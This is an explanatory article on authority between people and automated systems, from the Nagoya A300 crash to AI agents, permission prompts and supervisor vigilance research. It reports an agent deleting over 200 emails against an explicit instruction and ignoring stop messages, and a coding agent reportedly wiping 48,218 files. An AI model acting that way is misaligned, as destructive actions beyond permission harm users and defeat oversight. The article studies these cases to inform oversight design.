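# Authority between people and autonomous agents: who holds control, how it changes hands, and what this means for overseeing fast AI agents

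## What does it mean to have authority over a machine?

Many machines can run without a person and still accept commands from one. An airliner flies on autopilot until a pilot takes the controls, and a robot follows its route until an operator moves the joystick. Designers have to settle whether the person or the machine prevails when their commands differ, and how control passes between them. Engineers and psychologists have studied authority over machines for decades, mostly in aviation and robotics. They use the word to mean the right and power to control something even against another party that could also control it.

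The crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994 grew out of a conflict over control. The first officer was flying the Airbus A300 by hand towards the runway when, at about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the levers that command a go-around, the climb that follows an abandoned landing. He then engaged the autopilot, which came on in go-around mode. (A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given input or situation.) To descend to the approach path, he pushed the control column forward, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, towards nose-down. Meanwhile, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabilizer, a tail surface about three times as large, towards nose-up. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the two worked against each other for about 30 seconds. When the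 captain took the controls, at about 510 feet, even a full push on the column could not hold the nose down. He tried to go around, but the added thrust raised the nose further, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The crew had the right and the means to overrule the autopilot throughout. They could have taken back control of the stabilizer by turning the trim wheel on the centre console. But at first they did not know about the conflict, and later they did not have enough time. The Accident Investigation Commission's *Causes* (2022), the FAA's republication of Japan's official findings, lists among the causes the lack of a direct warning of the stabilizer's abnormal position and the captain's delay in taking control. The autopilot had disengaged at about 700 feet, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilot had left it.

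*§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the US electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. A rule like this gives a person formal authority over a machine, but not the time or information needed to use it. That authority becomes less useful the faster the machine acts.

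### AI agents, tool calls and permission prompts

AI agents now raise the same problem on ordinary computers. An AI agent pursues a task by using a language model to choose a sequence of actions and a conventional program to run them. The model only produces text, so it requests each action by writing a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs in a fixed format. A call might run a command or open a file. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. A permission prompt interrupts this loop before the program runs a call. The program shows a person one action, such as a command that deletes a folder, and waits until the person allows or refuses it.

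In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

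Yue's instruction resembled a permission prompt, but it was a line in the text the model worked from, so it restrained the agent only while the model had that line and followed it. A permission prompt is part of the program outside the model, and the action cannot run without an answer. Yue's inbox was very large, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes how a long session can fill the space a model has for text, at which point the program compresses the record to keep going. The instruction may well have been lost at that step, though Yue had not fully worked out what happened.

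### Automation, autonomy, ability and responsibility

People often discuss such cases in terms of how autonomous the machine is. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated process, such as a washing machine's cycle, follows a sequence set by its designers, while an autonomous one assesses its situation, plans and decides. On this view a cruise missile is automatic, however sophisticated, because people made all the choices before launch. Autonomy is also relative to a particular person and goal. An agent that may choose how to fix a bug, but not which bug to fix, is autonomous only about the method.

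Tessier and Dehais nevertheless prefer the concept of authority to that of autonomy, because authority describes a relation between a person and a machine, either of which may be wrong. Designers who think in terms of autonomy, which describes only the machine, easily come to treat the person as an infallible backup.

Ability is having the skill, information, tools and time to control something. Responsibility is both a duty assigned beforehand and the liability to answer for the result afterwards. A sensible design rule is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to exercise. The captain at Nagoya had the responsibility and the formal authority, but his ability shrank with every second that the stabilizer moved unnoticed. With AI agents, it is not even settled who is responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering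 is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation was to blame for what happened to Yue's inbox.

### Three grades of authority

"Who is in charge?" is too coarse a question for most of these cases. A more exact account comes from Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*. They start from a resource, which can be a physical thing such as a steering wheel or a sensor, or something abstract such as a task or a goal. One party has authority over the resource relative to another party, and it comes in three grades:

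- **Access**: the party may use the resource to reach a goal.
- **Pre-emptability**: the party may use the resource as soon as it needs to, taking it from the other party if necessary.
- **Control guarantee**: once the party controls the resource, the other cannot take it away.

Authority is relative, so a resource has as many authority relations as there are pairs of parties that might control it. A pilot, for example, may be able to take the controls from the autopilot but not from the captain. When one party gains authority, the other loses it, so if the person obtains a control guarantee, the machine can no longer pre-empt. The possible pairs between one person and one machine are listed below.

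| Machine | Person | When both need the resource |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Pre-emptability | Only the person can use it |
| Access | Pre-emptability | The person can take it at any time and keep it |
| Access | Access | Whoever has it keeps it, and the other waits |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take it from the other, and neither can keep it |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The machine can take it at any time and keep it |
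| Pre-emptability | No access | Only the machine can use it |

The control guarantee has no row of its own because it follows from a limit on the other party. A person's control of a resource is guaranteed exactly when the machine cannot pre-empt that control. The grades are therefore a little less neatly ordered than they look. In the access/access state, neither party has the right to take the resource, but whichever party has it holds it securely.

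When both sides have access, each must wait for the other to release the resource. Mercier and colleagues call this cooperation. It fails if a holder never finishes, because the other then waits forever. When both sides have pre-emptability, neither has to wait, but no transfer is final. The person can take the resource, the machine can take it back, and no rule ends the exchange. Mercier and colleagues call this competition and regard it as inefficient or even dangerous.

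When two agents have unequal authority, it is clear whose command prevails, but both still have to adjust to the change of control. In one of their examples, a robot is driving to a waypoint when the operator unexpectedly takes over its heading with a joystick. The robot has access to the steering and the operator has pre-emptability, so the operator's command takes precedence. The robot can no longer carry out its plan, and its software has to find a new one that fits the operator's action. The operator also has to know that control has moved, and in the group's own robot experiment most participants never understood such a change.

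Modern US rules put the autopilot and the crew in the access/pre-emptability state. The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires that each pilot have a quick way to disengage the autopilot. The FAA (2022) text of the rule also requires a distinct visual and auditory warning after disengagement, and prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew push against it. The warning addresses a case missing from the table, in which the autopilot has disengaged without the crew knowing and nobody is flying.

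The clause about pushing is directly relevant to Nagoya. In most modes of that A300, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes, the same push overrode the autopilot's command to the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer however hard the pilot pushed. The first officer could therefore take over the elevators with the column but needed a different control to take over the stabilizer. He and the autopilot were in effect competing for control of the aircraft's pitch, which depended on both surfaces. In 1993 Airbus had issued a modification that would have made such a push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet, but Airbus classed it as recommended, and the airline had put off installing it.

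**A coding agent with a stop button.** Suppose a developer lets an agent edit files and run commands on her computer, and can halt it with a button. This is again meant to be access for the machine and pre-emptability for the person, but whether it is depends on what the button stops. If it only prevents the next tool call, a command already running may still finish. If the agent can start background programs that restart its work, the state moves towards competition. The person also has to use the right control. Yue sent several messages telling OpenClaw to stop, but PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* reports that the agent apparently aborts on the single word "stop", which she never sent on its own. Like the first officer, she seems to have had a working override available but tried something else.

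Even when the button works perfectly, a machine can act too fast for a person to stop it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that in September 2026 a developer wrote, in a post since deleted, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had wiped 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. At that average rate of about 470 files a second, someone who needed ten seconds to notice and react would have lost about 4,700 files. An action that finishes before anyone can react carries a control guarantee in practice, even if the rules allow a person to interrupt it. A permission prompt addresses this by blocking an action until a person approves it, so the person decides before the machine's speed matters.

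### Sharing, trading and supervising

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in distinguishing sharing control from trading it. In sharing, the person and the computer work on the same function at the same time, so neither has to take control from the other. The computer may extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or reduce the person's effort, as a lane-keeping system does by adding torque to the driver's steering. They may also divide the function, with the driver steering and the computer holding the speed. In trading, only one of them performs the function at any moment, and they alternate. Airline pilots usually navigate by hand at takeoff, often give both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation in cruise, and may take either back for the descent.

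Inagaki's examples of sharing include the "supervisory override" on some aircraft, which lets a pilot add force when the autopilot's manoeuvre seems inadequate. The A300 had such an override in go-around mode. It was useful for briefly correcting the autopilot, but dangerous when a pilot pushed as if to take over.

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. This amounts to trading control, with the machine's turns much longer than the person's. The supervisor holds the right of pre-emptability but doesn't use it most of the time, and its usefulness depends on whether she notices when to act. A developer who gives a coding agent a task and watches its output scroll past is a supervisor. Scales of automation, which rank how much a machine may do before it must consult anyone, include many levels between doing a job by hand and supervising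 it.

### Who may change the division of control

Authority over a resource differs from authority to change who controls it. For example, a driver may be steering while the car has the authority to take over. Automation is adaptable if only the person can change the machine's share of control, and adaptive if the machine changes its own share. An arrangement has mixed initiative if either the person or the machine may start a change.

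According to Tessier and Dehais, a machine that changes its own share of authority can react faster than a person would, but in a purely adaptive arrangement people cannot take over whenever they want, even when they believe the machine is behaving wrongly. If every change is left to the person, she can anticipate trouble and step in, but performance suffers when she is slow or mistaken. Tessier and Dehais think mixed initiative is the most promising option, if designers tune it properly.

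Researchers use these terms differently. Inagaki calls automation adaptive only if control shifts in response to something like workload, performance or a change in the environment. If an air traffic controller tells a crew to use a different runway, one without equipment for automatic landing, and they switch the autopilot off, the allocation of control has changed, but by Inagaki's definition it has not adapted. "Adjustable autonomy" is the most confusing term. Tessier and Dehais use it for changes that only the person can make. Paul Scerri, Milind Tambe and colleagues used it for agents that vary their own autonomy and hand decisions to people when they judge it necessary, which is close to the opposite. Readers therefore have to check who starts the change.

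The meaning of "mixed initiative" has also loosened. Marti Hearst, introducing essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, describes it as a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. This description doesn't require that either be able to take control from the other. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, by contrast, Jiang and Arkin call initiative over part of a mission, from setting its goals to driving the motors, mixed only when each party may intervene and seize it. They point out that many robots described as mixed-initiative don't meet this definition because only the operator can seize control.

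A typical coding agent also fails this test. The developer decides in the settings which actions need approval, which is adaptable automation. The agent can start a transfer of control to her by stopping partway to ask a question, but it has no right to start a transfer from her to itself. If she does not answer, it waits.

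## How do designers decide what the machine may do alone?

Rules about authority settle whose command takes effect when a person and a machine disagree. Designers also have to decide, usually much earlier, which parts of the work the machine should do. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors proposed a general answer, in the form of a list, in a 1951 report on air traffic control.

They compared people and machines on eleven points. They considered people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Designers have usually taken the list as instructions to break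 a job into functions and give each one to whichever side does it better.

Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls their list "now well out of date" because sensors and computers now outperform people on many of its points. A coding agent that tries a fix, reads the error and tries something else is improvising, which the 1951 list counted as a human strength.

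The list has other weaknesses that updating its entries would not fix. A designer who follows it divides the work once, during design, although the better performer may change from hour to hour. An autopilot may hold an altitude more steadily than a pilot until one of its sensors ices over. People and machines can both do many functions well enough, and the list does not help a designer assign those. It also compares only abilities. At Nagoya the first officer and the autopilot could both move the aircraft's nose, and knowing which of them did it better would not have settled whose command took effect.

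### Ten levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their robot arms. It included a ten-level scale of how much of the operator's work a computer could take over. The table paraphrases the revised wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | Who has the last word |
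|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | Person |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Person |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Person, until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Computer |
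| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Computer |

At level 6, the computer gains final authority when the deadline for a veto expires. If the person is distracted or slow to answer, the action goes ahead, whereas at level 5 nothing would happen. Her veto is therefore useful only if she has enough time to use it. The 1978 wording gave the person ample time to stop the action and the 2000 version gave her only a restricted time, but neither specified how long.

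From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the machine acts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in how she finds out what it did. This difference matters because she cannot undo an action, or switch the machine off because of it, if she never learns that it happened.

### A separate level for each stage of the work

In the late 1970s a laboratory at MIT was developing a robot arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded a few positions and entered a short list of commands. The computer then turned the nut, pulled on it, and repeated the cycle until the resistance was so low that the nut had to be free. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

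This arm belongs near the bottom of the scale. The 1978 wording of level 1 covered a person who makes every decision and gives the computer a finished plan to carry out. A single number cannot show both that the person made every decision and that the computer did all of the physical work.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A machine that gathers information might only point a sensor, or it might filter out everything it classes as irrelevant. One that analyses information might extend a trend line or combine many readings into one warning. The ten levels apply mainly to choosing an action. A photocopier that sorts and staples pages automates more of the final stage than one that only prints them.

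They also proposed a procedure for using the model. The designer picks a provisional degree of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. She then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the design. Extensive automation of the first two stages is often acceptable if the machine is reliable. When mistakes could have serious consequences, she should be more careful about automating the choice of action.

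Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix it. In one configuration, the agent may read any file in the project but must ask permission before each edit or command. In another, it edits files and runs commands freely, then writes the developer a summary at the end.

| Stage | With permission prompts | Without permission prompts |
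|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the agent picks which files and logs to read | High |
| Analysing it | High: the agent arrives at a diagnosis | High |
| Choosing an action | Level 5: the agent proposes, the developer approves | Level 7: the agent acts, then reports |
| Carrying it out | High: the program makes the approved change | High |

The permission prompts change only one row. They let the developer approve or reject every edit, but she judges each edit by a diagnosis the agent made from files it selected. If the agent missed the log that shows the real cause, the prompt will not reveal the omission. To find it, she would have to read some of the files herself, taking back part of the first two stages.

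Level 7 also overstates how well the configuration without prompts keeps the developer informed. At that level the computer always informs the person, but an agent that writes its own summary can leave actions out. An omitted action is at level 8 if the developer can look it up in a complete log, and at level 9 if she can't.

### Levels for cars and for AI agents

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known descendant of these scales, which is for cars. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, though the car may warn her or brake briefly. At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4 the car still drives itself only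 under certain conditions, but it can bring itself to safety without the driver's help. At level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

From level 3 upward, the car, rather than the driver, watches the road. Manufacturers assign these levels themselves, based on what they designed a feature to do, so a car can fall short of its assigned level.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision, defining it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a simple program that runs calculations unattended all day has much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step.

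Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. To show that developers can choose among the levels, they imagine one agent at all five, with the same model, tools and request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research and asks the agent for summaries or search queries. At level 2 she is a collaborator who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the agent leads, and she is a consultant who can pause it, comment and request changes but may not be able to take over the work directly. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it cannot proceed without her, for example because it needs a password or her approval for an action. At level 5 she is an observer with a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

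At around level 3, the user loses what Mercier and colleagues call pre-emptability over the work itself. From there on she can still halt the agent, but she may not be able to continue the work in its place.

An approver has the same power as the person at level 5 of the 1978 scale, but only over actions that require her approval. The agent takes all other actions without asking, which puts them at level 7 or higher. Her control therefore depends heavily on a list of actions that she or the developer drew up before the work began. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be hard for an agent to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

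Under one proposal, an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover a particular set of tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool that can alter a database would have to renew the certificate.

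The test they propose is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent misses a chosen score, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. But this partly measures capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. An agent designed to work without any user involvement would miss level 5 if it failed half its tasks, because it would not pass the first round.

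### How researchers used levels in 2026

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use Feng's levels to help organisations rate the risk of their agents. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including whether people can reverse its actions, how many systems it can reach, and how many people a mistake could harm.

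A single score of 3 makes an agent high-risk, whatever its level of autonomy, so even an agent that acts only on command is high-risk if its actions are irreversible. Liu and colleagues also average the scores, supposedly to separate low risk from medium, but the average never changes the result. When no score is 3, a single 2 makes the agent medium-risk, and if there are no 2s either, the average is exactly 1. The highest score determines the risk tier in nearly every case. Autonomy level 5 can override it, and levels 3 and 4 matter only in cases that the assessor considers borderline.

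*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical proposal that autonomy depends on the task, the context and the way the team works together. The same agent might therefore deploy a prototype by itself but need approval to deploy medical software. The paper distinguishes four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change the collaboration itself, for instance by bringing in other agents. A passive tool has none of these, and an "autonomous orchestrator" has all four.

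When Hasan and colleagues match their own five levels to the 1978 scale, the ranges overlap. Level 6 on the older scale corresponds both to an agent that may only execute the tasks it receives and to one that may also split them up and start new ones. The overlap occurs because the older scale describes how much say a person has over one decision. It doesn't cover a machine's power to create further decisions, which is much of what makes an AI agent hard to follow. Hasan and colleagues include this power in their scheme, but they have only illustrated the scheme on a requirements-analysis tool and have not yet shown that it helps a team.

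### Are levels useful at all?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to dividing tasks between people and machines at all. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the Fitts list.) They deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Giving a computer a task changes the person's remaining work, often in ways the designer did not expect. A developer who switches from writing code to reviewing an agent's code, for example, needs different skills. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask instead how to make the machine a good member of a team.

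In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels focused too much attention on the computer and too little on its collaboration with the people in charge. It wanted designers to set out how people and computers would divide the functions, and to let that division change during a mission.

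In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues listed seven "myths" about autonomous systems, including the idea that autonomy has only one dimension. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues separate two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine with plenty of freedom and little ability is a hazard, but a scale that ranks only freedom would rate it the same as a competent machine with equal freedom.

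They also compare joint work to a duet, in which each musician must coordinate with the other even if the notes are the same as in a solo. This coordination requires the partners to have complementary abilities. For example, a person can help a robot choose a route only if its navigation software accepts outside guidance. Two robots at the same level may differ completely in this respect.

Tessier and Dehais make a more practical complaint, that the scales come without rules for switching levels. The agent repairing the online shop might reasonably work at level 7 on the product pages and drop to level 5 when it reaches the payment code, but someone has to decide what triggers the change and whether the developer or the agent makes it. Tessier and Dehais add that roles cannot change within a level, and that a few fixed levels cannot cover the variety of situations in a real mission.

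David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had run experiments on levels of automation, responded to this sort of criticism in 2017 and 2018. Endsley argued that levels remain a central part of design. Anyone who builds a machine that can act has to decide how much it does before a person steps in, whether or not they use a scale of levels.

There is also evidence that the choice matters. In their earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) when the computer selected among the options. But performance was worse when the person and the computer generated the options jointly than when either generated them alone. An intermediate level of automation therefore does not reliably produce an intermediate result.

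Kaber was more willing to concede that the existing frameworks rest on untested assumptions, but he wanted researchers to improve the models. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the necessary data were still missing. In 1951, Fitts and his co-authors had already called for research to collect them. In 1985, a reviewer named Price concluded that designers would need a lot of data on human performance, calibrated to the specific conditions of each new design, and that such data would probably never exist.

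The critics have the stronger argument about prediction, because nobody can tell from an agent's level how well a person will supervise it. Levels are easier to defend as descriptions, because a well-defined level specifies what happens if the overseer does nothing. At level 5 of the 1978 scale, the agent waits for the overseer's approval before acting, while at level 6 it acts unless she stops it.

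Even as a description, a level of automation omits how often the supervisor has to decide. Suppose two agents both work at level 5, and she needs 30 seconds to check a request properly. If one agent sends her three requests a day, she can check them all before deciding. If the other sends 200 an hour, she would need 100 minutes of checking for every hour of its work. She must then either delay the agent or approve actions she has not checked.

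An overseer also needs to know whether the "user" is a person. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent at their lowest level of autonomy may take all its orders from one at the highest, with no person directing either. Liu and colleagues guard against this by giving a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member.

The people using an agent may not know what role its designers gave them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some also hesitated to instruct the agent because they could not tell how far it would go in response.

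## What does supervising a machine do to the supervisor?

A person has to do whatever work designers don't automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants where a computer ran the process in normal conditions and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong. She argued that this arrangement erodes the abilities operators need in order to take over.

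### Bainbridge's ironies

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to replace them with automation, but she can only automate the tasks she knows how to. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Automation also takes away the easy parts, which can make the difficult parts harder. The operator is left mostly watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

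Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent her shifts watching a computer do this may now perform like a beginner. If her first correction has an odd effect, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the correction. Something is also usually wrong already when she takes over, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

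The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would lack.

Even an operator who knows the plant well needs to know its current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond to an emergency immediately has no time for that preparation.

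Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

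An operator may also be unable to judge what she sees. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so she cannot check its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the job, she has little basis for doing so. For her to follow the details, the computer would have to use methods she understands and work at her speed, even if this made it less efficient. A coding agent would likewise lose much of its value if it worked only as fast as a developer could read.

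Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was unrealistic. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

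In her short paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from industrial practice. Experimenters later tested parts of her argument separately.

### Why supervisors miss failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel, both by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

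The automated routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, a word that suggests too much trust in a good machine. But some of these participants had consistently poor automation, so its consistency seems to have mattered as well as its quality.

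When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that much of the complacency came from having other work to do. A developer who starts an agent and then answers her email is in a more dangerous position than one who only watches it. The result doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, since the sessions lasted only half an hour.

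Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Similarly, they concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not report it.

The events supervisors look for are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

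There are two possible explanations for these misses. Rarity might make people worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or it might make them demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets a person reports, and F is the share of target-free searches in which she reports a target. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means she distinguishes targets better, and a higher c means she demands more evidence before reporting one.

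Suppose a screener catches 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of the other images. Her sensitivity, d′, is about 2.95 and her response bias, c, is 0. If she becomes more cautious about reporting, so that c rises to about 0.95 while d′ stays the same, she catches only 70% of targets, but her false alarm rate falls to about 0.8%. With 10 targets in 1,000 images, her misses rise from about 1 to 3, while her false alarms fall from about 69 to 8. Her caution is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if one miss can destroy a database and a false alarm wastes a minute.

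Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift did not differ reliably between professional searchers and novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

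Telling people after each search whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn not to expect a target. A developer who approves hundreds of harmless commands presumably learns not to expect a harmful one.

People may also miss targets for other reasons. Searchers could catch their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last response, which suggests that they had sometimes answered too fast. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and attributed misses mainly to wandering attention. The cause matters when designing a supervisor's job, because a warning about the consequences of misses might make her more willing to raise an alarm but won't necessarily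 keep her attentive for an afternoon.

These experiments mostly used pictures. Deciding whether a command is dangerous takes reasoning as well as looking, so the miss rates do not apply directly to permission prompts.

### The cost of being out of the loop

After noticing a failure, a supervisor still has to deal with it. People have difficulty resuming a task after a machine has been doing it, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop problem." In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that helps with decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed.

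People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. With more automation, people had lower awareness and recovered less well, and they did not report a lower workload. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. They inferred this from varying how much control people had, since they could not observe the change in thinking directly. It would explain why someone can watch every step and still be unprepared to take over.

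In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments, including this one, to see whether the problem grows with the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. They ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and also ranked the results. The correlation between the two rankings can range from −1, when the orders are exactly opposite, to +1, when they match.

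| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The benefit for workload was less certain. Six experiments found that people reported less workload with more automation, but four found no relation and two found the opposite.

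The loss was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation. They advised designers to let people share in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

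The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the same team ran both. It is also a rank correlation, so it measures how consistently performance got worse, not by how much. A drop of 2% in every comparison could produce the same figure as a drop of 50%.

If the boundary is real, permission prompts are on the riskier side of it, because the agent still chooses the action. To stay on the safer side, the agent repairing the online shop would have to explain why customers were paying twice and let the developer work out the fix. She would then lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

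### Do professionals lose as much?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators used a computerised system to run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. At some point, a valve failed to close.

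With more automation, the operators did not respond significantly worse to the valve, and they scored better on a measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the model in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They argued that the valve broke while the computerised procedures kept working, and that a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. In a proper test, the procedures would have disappeared or recommended a wrong step.

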